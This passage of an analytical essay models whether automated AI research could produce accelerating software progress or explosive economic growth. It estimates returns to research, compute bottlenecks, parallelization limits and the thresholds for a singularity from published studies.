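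One sign of that weakness is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ, which averages 1.40 across their three fields. A value that high would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill accept that values above one are unrealistic, but hope that the data still determine the ratio r reasonably well. This hope has some basis, since economy-wide data also determine r better than they determine λ and β separately.

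### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill also made a second estimate for language models, which shows how much depends on the choice of research input. Instead of counting papers, they looked at OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their growth rates were:

- 1.1 a year for the efficiency of training language models, or about threefold
- 0.85 a year for OpenAI's staff, or about 2.3-fold
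- 1.3 a year for its spending on computing, or about 3.7-fold

If staff were the only research input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and some of the progress came from having far more computing for such experiments. To include both, let research input be

S = K^ε·L^(1−ε),

where K is computing, L is research labour, and ε is the percentage rise in S when computing rises by 1 per cent. Ho and Whitfill take ε from budgets, because in a competitive market each input's share of spending equals its exponent. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, which gives computing a share of 59 per cent. Leaving out staff who do no research and adding pay in shares and other research costs brings the figure to about 75 per cent. They use the midpoint, 0.67.

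Research input then grew at

g_S = 0.67·1.3 + 0.33·0.85 = 1.15,

so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

An r of 0.96 describes what happens when a company expands its staff and computing together. In a software loop, only the labour grows. With K fixed, 1 per cent more automated researchers raises S by only 0.33 per cent, so the condition for acceleration becomes

(1 − ε)·r > 1.

The left side is 0.33 · 0.96, or 0.32. Crediting staff alone would have given 1.3, four times as much. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates from 1.26 to 0.42 and from 1.89 to 0.63, so all their central estimates fall below the threshold.

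This is the best reason in the existing data to doubt that software alone could produce runaway progress, but it depends on ε staying at two thirds. At that value, extra researchers can moderately make up for a shortage of computing, and nobody has established whether they can in practice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this at four AI companies, but its two specifications give opposite answers. Budgets also show an extra researcher's value only under conditions where researchers are human and scarce.

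### How fast is efficiency growing?

The other uncertain number is the growth rate of efficiency, for which published estimates range from almost nothing to tenfold a year. Most of the rates below come from reviews by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale. Chan and colleagues cite it as finding that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The last three columns apply each rate to OpenAI's inputs.

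| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r, staff only | r, staff and computing | (1 − ε)·r, computing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Pretraining of language models | 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Running a model at a fixed science-test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Training, from many benchmarks | 6.3-fold | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
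| All stages of training | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.66 |

With staff as the only input, r is above one for every measure except the lowest. With computing fixed and ε at two thirds, even tenfold growth does not bring r above one. Much of the disagreement about whether software progress can run away is therefore about what counts as research input. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 using a model that leaves out computing for experiments.

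The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, in which developers train the model to reason or use tools, and Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out this progress. If later stages have improved faster than pretraining, a threefold rate understates progress and these estimates of r are too low.

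The lowest rate comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. The main scale-dependent innovation is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which has a small advantage in small training runs and a very large one in big runs.

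Growing hardware therefore accounts for part of what looks like progress in software. The transformer would have been worth much less to a developer whose hardware had stayed at its 2012 level. This biases r upwards, but a value of 0.03 would be too low. A developer that stopped buying hardware today could still do enormous training runs, and a new idea as good as the transformer would deliver its full benefit at that scale. The developer would only miss the further gains that old ideas bring as training runs get larger. It is unclear how much of the 2,700-fold gain came from this effect, so the right value lies somewhere between the first row and the others.

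### Whose research counts?

The estimates based on OpenAI also attribute all progress to the company's own staff and computing, although its researchers read papers from universities and other companies. For example, residual connections, which make it possible to train networks with many layers, came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. A count of papers on language would miss that work too.

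Leaving out other researchers matters only if their numbers grow at a different rate, which is likely. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. University staff and computing probably grow more slowly than those of AI companies. If research input for the whole field grew by 0.6 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.8 instead of 0.96. This is very close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate based on papers, so measuring one company's input instead of the whole field's may explain most of the gap between their two results for language models.

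There is also a case for the narrow measure. Ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them in training runs as large as those companies use. If so, counting university researchers equally would overstate their contribution. But they surely contribute something, and leaving them out probably makes the estimates from OpenAI alone too low.

### Cheaper or smarter?

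A software loop depends on the cost of running automated researchers, not training them. The table's rate for running costs is therefore more relevant, but it comes from a small set of openly available models and one science test, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

None of these measures counts new abilities directly. Efficiency compares how much computing old and new software need for a task both can do, so the first program able to debug a large training run adds nothing to it. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose converting abilities into efficiency. A new ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They think this increases r significantly.

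The definition is sensible, but nobody has measured the conversion rate. Ho and Whitfill point out that greater intelligence may be worth far more to research than greater numbers, which would raise r. They also note that output measured as intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

Taking all this together, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop by itself drives accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. This seems too high to me based on the historical data alone, because the correction for computing is large and most of the corrections in the other direction are guesses.

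### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI provided new evidence in November 2026, when it published the record of its own pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record tracks loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

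Progress in pretraining has clearly sped up, but loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast. Under the standard scaling laws, each doubling of effective compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) cuts the reducible loss, the part that better models can still remove, by a fixed percentage. As less of it remains, steady growth in effective compute lowers loss more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the exponential growth rate of effective compute would therefore have to rise more than sevenfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow more than ten-million-fold a year.

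Growth on that scale is hard to believe. More probably, OpenAI found methods or data that changed the relationship between computing and loss. Such a discovery could be extremely valuable, but to estimate r, we would need to know how many extra researchers it is worth, and nobody can yet say.

If efficiency growth really did rise several-fold, a feedback loop with r above one could have caused it, but the timing fits poorly. In the example with exponents from Ho and Whitfill's averages, progress becomes seven times as fast only more than a year after machines take over all the research. In March 2026, AI systems were still doing only 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development without close supervision. OpenAI may have been further ahead, but it was probably not close to full automation.

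AI assistance is a more plausible cause. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. If similar tools made OpenAI's researchers much more productive, progress would have sped up whatever the value of r.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI's help with AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that, for this to happen, each additional point on an index of AI capability, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore about three fifths as strong as it needs to be, although it has been getting stronger. The estimate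 is shaky because engineers can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2026 that spending on computing was tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady growth in research input eventually produces steady growth in efficiency, not acceleration. OpenAI's tripling is a continuous growth rate of 1.1 per year, slightly below the 1.3 that Ho and Whitfill used for its earlier growth. More computing probably helped, but on these figures it does not explain why progress sped up in 2026.

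Information from Anthropic suggests that outsiders have underestimated software progress. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing went into training Claude, Anthropic's model, which would lead them to credit hardware with gains that came from software. Suppose they explain a twelvefold yearly gain in effective computing by four times as much hardware and three times the efficiency. If hardware only doubled, efficiency must have grown sixfold, and r with staff as the only input rises from 1.3 to 2.1.

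But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even small training runs can depend on experiments that use a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Kaplan's account therefore supports both faster growth in efficiency and a large role for computing in producing that growth, which have opposite effects on (1 − ε)·r.

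### Experiments that could measure r

Historical data cannot separate these explanations, because staff, computing and AI assistance all grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would change one of these inputs and hold the others fixed.

A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to its research teams and compare how much they improve the software. If teams with a tenth of the usual budget did almost as well, ε would be small. At OpenAI's growth rates, (1 − ε)·r exceeds one only if ε is below 0.16 when efficiency grows threefold a year, or below 0.53 when it grows tenfold. Estimates of ε based on budgets range from 0.59 to 0.75, so even an imprecise experiment could be informative.

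Researchers could also test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they carry over reliably, automated researchers could do most of their work with small experiments, and a fixed supply of hardware would slow them less. Other experiments could vary algorithms and training data separately. If most progress comes from better data, a loop that improves only algorithms would be weaker than the estimates imply, although AI systems can also produce and filter data.

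To isolate the effect of AI assistance, a company could give comparable teams the same problems and computing power but different generations of AI systems. The difference in their progress would show how much research input rises as AI improves, without relying on engineers' impressions.

Measuring β would require comparable teams to improve software from different years on the same hardware. Suppose that in a month one team raises the efficiency of 2023 software by 20 per cent, while another, starting with software 27 times as efficient, achieves only 10 per cent. The growth rate has halved while A has risen 27-fold, which implies a β of about 0.2. However, today's researchers already know what worked after 2023, so AI systems trained only on older text might be better subjects.

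*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such experiments are unlikely to teach us much in the next year or two. Current AI systems probably cannot do every part of the research, so adding more of them will bring diminishing returns, even if a system that could do every part would set off runaway progress. This is a good objection to experiments that add AI researchers and check whether progress accelerates. It is a weaker objection to experiments that randomise human researchers' computing budgets to measure how much they depend on hardware.

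Cost is a bigger obstacle there, because testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could help without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the last of these.

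## What could hold back automated AI research?

An r above one leads to accelerating progress only if research input S grows as fast as the number of automated researchers. S may grow more slowly if the automated researchers run short of hardware for experiments, have to wait for people to do tasks that AI cannot, or become too numerous to divide the work usefully. Each of these limits changes the condition for acceleration.

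### Running short of hardware

Researchers can partly make up for scarce computing by choosing their experiments more carefully or running them on smaller models. How far this works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs as

S = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated), and γ is the weight on computing. When σ is one, this becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), the form behind the earlier correction for computing, with γ in place of ε.

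Suppose K and L both start at one, γ is two thirds, and computing stays fixed while researchers multiply. Research input then rises as follows:

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 174 |
| No limit | 1 | 1.5 | no limit | no limit |

In a software loop, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to A. Putting the long-run behaviour of S into dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion:

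| Labour and computing | S in the long run | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| σ above one | proportional to A | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to one | proportional to A^(1−γ) | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 |
| σ below one | stops at a ceiling | φ > 1 |

If σ is above one, the condition is the same as r > 1. If σ is below one, λ drops out and the outcome depends only on φ, the standing-on-shoulders exponent. Once S reaches its ceiling, additional automated researchers add nothing, and A grows as it would with a fixed number of people. Its growth rate then falls toward zero if φ is below one, as in Jones's model, and stays constant if φ equals one, as in Romer's. Growth accelerates only if φ is above one, but in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and most estimates of φ, including those for chips and AI software,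 are below one.

Research input can still surge when σ is below one, because its ceiling can be very high. With γ at two thirds, it can rise up to fivefold if σ is 0.8, 38-fold if σ is 0.9 and about 2,200-fold if σ is 0.95.

Even if σ is above one, progress may not accelerate straight away. At the starting mix of inputs, 1 per cent more labour raises S by only 0.33 per cent, whatever σ is. If σ is 2.58, 1 per cent more labour raises S by 0.67 per cent with ten times as many researchers, and by 0.89 per cent with a hundred times as many. If r is also 1.26, the earlier estimate for computer vision, acceleration begins at about 28 times the original number of researchers. A company that automated all its research could pass that point immediately, since OpenAI's hardware could do the work of millions of researchers.

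### Four companies and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. A company that minimises its costs uses more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant,

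where w is the wage and p is the price of computing. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can replace computing easily.

They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's best model. The input is the number of such experiments, which is research computing divided by the computing used to train that model. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they multiply both quantities by the same factor. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

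The two versions also disagree in most of the robustness checks (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | σ, total research computing | σ, experiments near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

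Whitfill and Wu say their checks produced qualitatively similar results, but with different computing prices, even the first version gives a σ slightly below one.

The versions conflict because computing became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier models grew enormously. Companies bought far more computing per employee, which looks like substituting computing for labor. But the price of an experiment at the scale of the best model rose faster than wages, and companies did not replace those experiments with staff.

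Neither version is convincing. Adding the size of the best model to the regression completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if total computing were the right input. The alternative has worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts training computing on both sides of the regression. I would give the −0.10 little weight, since it reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative wages in companies doing similar amounts of training.

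The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changes over time would bias both versions.

Evidence from other industries suggests that σ is below one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs commonly complement each other elsewhere in the economy, and that this should inform expectations about AI research. This is a reasonable starting point, but estimates from other industries describe fairly modest changes in the mix of inputs, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands while hardware stays fixed. σ may not be constant over such a range. Whitfill suggested in a forum comment that it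 could fall over time, in which case an explosion might begin and then fizzle out.

Cunningham and colleagues call the existing findings inconclusive. They suggest running experiments with randomised budgets and asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Such a survey would be inexpensive and could help to estimate γ and λ, but it would help little with σ. With γ at two thirds, doubling the researchers raises research input by 20 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 30 per cent if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell the difference. Asking about ten or a hundred times as many researchers would distinguish between values of σ much better, although managers have no experience of such a change.

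### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli sets aside the hardware needed for experiments and asks what happens if AI can do only some research tasks. Research consists of many tasks, and people do those that AI can't. Here σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. It is below one, which means the tasks complement one another.

If AI could do every task, research input would eventually grow in proportion to the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run, which rises as A^η. Acceleration would then require λ·η/β > 1, the efficiency condition given earlier.

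Now suppose instead that AI labour is unlimited, so the automated tasks never cause a delay. All L people concentrate on the share h of tasks that only they can do, and research input is at most

L/h^(1/(1−σ)).

If σ is zero, reducing h from 100 to 10 per cent raises this ceiling tenfold, because the same people can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, the ceiling rises about 370-fold, since abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for slow progress on the others. If h shrinks as A^(−μ), the ceiling rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Acceleration then requires

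λ·μ/((1 − σ)·β) > 1.

In the long run research input grows at the slower of the two rates, so an explosion requires both conditions to hold.

### How fast do the two margins improve?

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of research input, so Tadepalli writes each condition as a ratio of growth rates. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, a weighted average of four published rates in which the falling cost of running models gets half the weight. Research input grows by 0.86 a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies. The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

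The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of such tasks. Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50 per cent probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this to software. The remaining step is to ask how much work consists of tasks of each length. In a set of 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls roughly as that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The capability return is

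1.31 · 0.46 · 1.93 / ((1 − 0.61) · 0.86),

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The ranges span the published estimates but do not reflect how likely each one is to be right. The data come from a period when people did most of the research. The simulations also do not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

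The efficiency return is so close to one that the result is very sensitive to judgement calls. If Tadepalli had relied only on the cost of running models, the main estimate would be 1.36, and the efficiency condition would hold in about three quarters of simulations instead of 56 per cent. If research input had included computing for experiments, growing by 1.15 a year in total, the estimate would be 0.80, and the condition would hold in about 30 per cent of simulations.

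Of the six inputs, the growth rate of efficiency has the most effect on whether a simulation explodes. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in that outcome, while knowing the other five together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The capability estimate is also weakly supported. The exponent of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

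Some work might always need a person, however good AI becomes. The capability condition would then fail, but research input could still grow a great deal. If people were always needed for 1 per cent of tasks, research input could rise about 130,000-fold with σ at 0.61, but only 100-fold with σ at zero. Nobody has estimated this σ for AI research, and Tadepalli's value comes from a model of the whole economy. The value of σ has little effect on how many simulations explode, but a very large effect on how far progress could go before the need for human work limited it.

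The shortage of hardware for experiments is a further constraint. Suppose labour and computing combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one and a weight of two thirds on computing, and research input grows by 1.15 a year. The efficiency return then falls from 1.07 to about 0.27 and the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.86, so neither condition is met.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

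In the idea production function, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If engineers at a robot factory double its productivity in a year and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers would double it in ten minutes.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses a similar factory to show why this is implausible. Engineers have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, and adding staff cannot eliminate the wait between rounds.

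λ already allows for duplicated effort, but a constant λ means that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage. Trammell argues that at any moment there is a maximum number of researchers whom existing tools can keep usefully busy. Above that number, the effective λ falls to zero. Better tools raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing at a time.

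Whether a software loop accelerates depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If the ceiling rises by ψ per cent when A rises by 1 per cent, and ψ is below one, usable research input eventually grows in proportion to A^ψ, and acceleration requires ψ·r > 1. The table applies this condition to Trammell's three cases, using the earlier example with λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 and initial growth of 100 per cent a year. It assumes the ceiling limits research from the start.

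| Ceiling relative to the number of researchers | ψ | Outcome | A after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at least as fast | 1 or more | singularity after 3.3 years, as without a ceiling | 2,150 times |
| Rises more slowly, but fast enough for acceleration | 0.75 | singularity after 6.7 years | 54 times |
| Rises just fast enough for exponential growth | 0.5 | steady growth of 100% a year | 20 times |

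If ψ is below 0.5 in this example, growth fades. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to use them, so past growth rates are weak evidence about ψ. An r below one would still rule out a software explosion, but an r above one would no longer be enough to produce one.

### Waiting and coordinating

AI researchers, too, have to search step by step and learn from earlier results, because no company could have enough chips to try everything at once. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

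Individual experiments also take time, because each step of a training run starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make any one run much faster. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems are inherently sequential, including mathematical reasoning and the simulation of physical systems. Faster chips or methods that need fewer steps would help, but developing them also takes research.

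The other difficulty is coordination. Adding researchers helps only if they can find different things worth doing and learn from one another's results. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows instead of training for years, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts that automation could raise the ceiling a great deal at the outset, but points out that the increase would still be finite.

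But a large jump could matter a lot. Suppose the ceiling starts at a thousand times the initial number of automated researchers. In the example above, it would start to slow progress only after 2.9 years, when software would be a thousand times as efficient as at the start and improving eight times as fast. The ceiling would then prevent or delay a singularity, but most of what people worry about would already have happened.

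Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell's example is quantum mechanics, which might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. AI systems are currently much less varied than human teams, though different training may eventually make them more varied.

### Better judgement about what to try

Automated researchers could also become better at choosing experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste. A team with good taste wastes less compute and needs fewer parallel attempts. Tadepalli's model leaves out most of this effect because it counts ability beyond the best human researchers only as higher efficiency on a given task.

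*TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts and expresses the result as a multiplier on computing. Since the release of GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, had assumed about 8 points. With the faster rate, improvements in judgement alone produce accelerating progress in 88 per cent of that model's simulations, up from 51 per cent. This assumes that the recent rate continues and that the unmeasured parts of judgement do not hold progress back.

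Better judgement could make a large difference if labour and computing are complements. Suppose it lets fixed hardware do A^θ times as much useful experimentation, with θ no greater than one. Research input then keeps growing as A^θ instead of stopping at a ceiling, and the condition φ > 1 becomes

φ + θ·λ > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. *TasteVal* estimates that those points nearly double the multiplier, which gives a rough value for θ of 0.98. At the older rate of 8 points per doubling of the multiplier, θ is about 0.56. If θ is close to one, a shortage of hardware would hardly change the original condition, r > 1. These estimates of θ assume that the measured judgement carries over to the experiments that matter most at AI companies, which is far from certain.

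### Testing larger and larger teams

Trammell proposes giving growing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. If 100 agents made progress ten times as fast as one, λ would be 0.5 over that range. If 10,000 agents made progress only 20 times as fast as one, λ would be down to 0.15 between 100 and 10,000 agents. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they raise the limit on the speedup from adding agents.

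The experiment has to separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of ideas, because a larger team also uses up the easy improvements sooner. One way would be to compare how long each team takes to reach the same level of efficiency from the same starting point. Then β would affect all the teams equally.

Trammell suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as a test problem. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The typical record therefore improved speed by less than 5 per cent. A team might have been able to divide up these many small steps, or might have had to take them in order.

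METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion. The short training time is also a drawback for Trammell's purpose, because a team could complete about 1,000 runs one after another in a day, whereas a run at the largest scale can take months. The contest would therefore be a much better test of how well AI researchers coordinate than of how long they would have to wait for results.

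## When would automation make the whole economy's growth explode?

A software loop improves AI on a fixed stock of chips. If machines can also do ordinary work, their output can pay for more machines. Growth can then explode even when r is well below one, provided machines take over enough of the work people do now.

### When machines do everything

Suppose machines do all production and all research. Output is Y = A·K, where K is the stock of machines, and society reinvests a fixed share i of it. Leaving out depreciation, the stock grows at the rate

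g_K = i·A.

If a fixed share of the machines does research, research input S grows as fast as K, and g_A changes at the proportional rate λ·g_K − β·g_A. In Jones's model, the extra researchers come from population growth, and the two terms eventually cancel. When the extra research input comes from investment in machines instead, every improvement in A makes K grow faster, so the first term keeps rising and growth never settles at a constant rate.

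Eventually g_A rises in proportion to A, as g_K does. A quantity proportional to A grows at the rate g_A, so g_A = λ·g_K − β·g_A, which gives

g_A = λ·g_K/(1 + β).

On this path g_A rises by g_A² a year, and A becomes infinite after 1/g_A years, or

t* = (1 + β)/(λ·g_K).

With λ = 1 and a stock of machines that initially grows by 10 per cent a year, the results are:

| φ | β | Initial growth of A | Singularity after |
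|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 15 years |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 20 years |
| −2.1 | 3.1 | 2.4% | 41 years |
| −9 | 10 | 0.9% | 110 years |

A lower φ delays the explosion but cannot prevent it. Even with φ = −99, it happens after about 1,000 years. The software loop explodes only if r is above one, because only better software can add researchers. In a fully automated economy, machines can build more machines without any new ideas, so growth is already exponential and each new idea speeds it up.

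The delays that Ord described rule out a literal infinity here too, since factories and power stations take time to build.

### When machines do part of the work

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked whether growth could explode before machines do everything. In the notation used here, let machines do a share a of the tasks in production and a share b of those in research, with

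Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a) and S = K^b·L^(1−b).

These equations set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to one. Now follow a 1 per cent rise in A around the loop, with a constant population. Output rises, investment rises with it, and in the long run capital is 1/(1 − a) per cent higher. That raises research input by b/(1 − a) per cent, which eventually raises A by r times as much. Growth explodes if

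r·b/(1 − a) > 1.

The left side is the loop gain, which is the further percentage rise that a 1 per cent rise causes after one trip around the loop. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and r is 2, the gain is 2 and growth explodes. If r is 0.32, as the American productivity data suggest, the gain is only 0.32. As a approaches one, the gain rises without limit for any positive r and b, which agrees with the result for full automation.

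Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that Trammell found an error in the 2019 proof of this condition and supplied a correct proof. Jones then asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a simpler argument and published its answer. The argument uses A^β and K^(1−a) as variables instead of A and K, which reduces the two equations to one whose solution becomes infinite exactly when the gain exceeds one.

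### Research fields that improve one another

Explosive growth is hard to start in general technology because its r is low. Chips and AI software have improved much faster for a given increase in research, and both make automated workers cheaper everywhere else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore model a network of research sectors with two feedbacks. In the technological feedback, better chips help software researchers, better software helps chip designers, and both help the rest of the economy. In the economic feedback, higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

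A simplified version shows how the parts add up. Suppose AI does the same share x of labour's tasks in every sector, and the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. Research input then rises by x per cent in each field, and technology in each field eventually rises by x·r. Better software and better chips each enlarge the AI workforce one for one. Better general technology raises output by its own increase divided by labour's share of income, once ordinary capital has caught up, and the extra output buys more chips. The AI workforce also raises output directly, by x per cent. Growth therefore explodes if

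x·(r_software + r_hardware + r_general/labour share + 1) > 1.

The estimate for chips, β = 0.2 with λ = 1, gives an r of 5 for hardware. With 1.2 for software, 0.32 for general technology and a labour share of two thirds, the sum in brackets is 7.7. The threshold depends heavily on which loops are running:

| Feedback included | Sum in brackets | Share of labour's tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output and general technology | 1.5 | 68% |
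| The same, plus software | 2.7 | 37% |
| The same, plus software and hardware | 7.7 | 13% |

Davidson and colleagues also get 13 per cent, using returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of language models. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they say that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double long-run growth. They find that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards an explosion as automating a task in goods production. The ratio is five in the simplified version, so their full model must weight the sectors differently, but in both versions the low threshold comes mainly from hardware.

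The r of 5 for chips is therefore important, but it measures transistor density, while the loop depends on computing per dollar. If computing per dollar had improved only half as fast as density for the same research, r for hardware would be 2.5 and the threshold in the simplified version would rise to 19 per cent. Using the r of 5 also assumes that chip research will keep yielding the returns it did between 1971 and 2014.

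Davidson and colleagues note that growth could take many decades to explode in an economy just above the threshold.

### A singularity within six years

A much faster scenario in the same paper assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, this leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation does not forecast when software research will be fully automated.

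In the simplified version, software contributes 1.2 to the loop gain and everything else contributes 0.05·6.5, or 0.32, for a total of 1.52. The small amount of automation elsewhere matters most if software alone falls just short of producing explosive growth. With that automation, r for software needs to exceed only 0.68, rather than one, for growth to explode.

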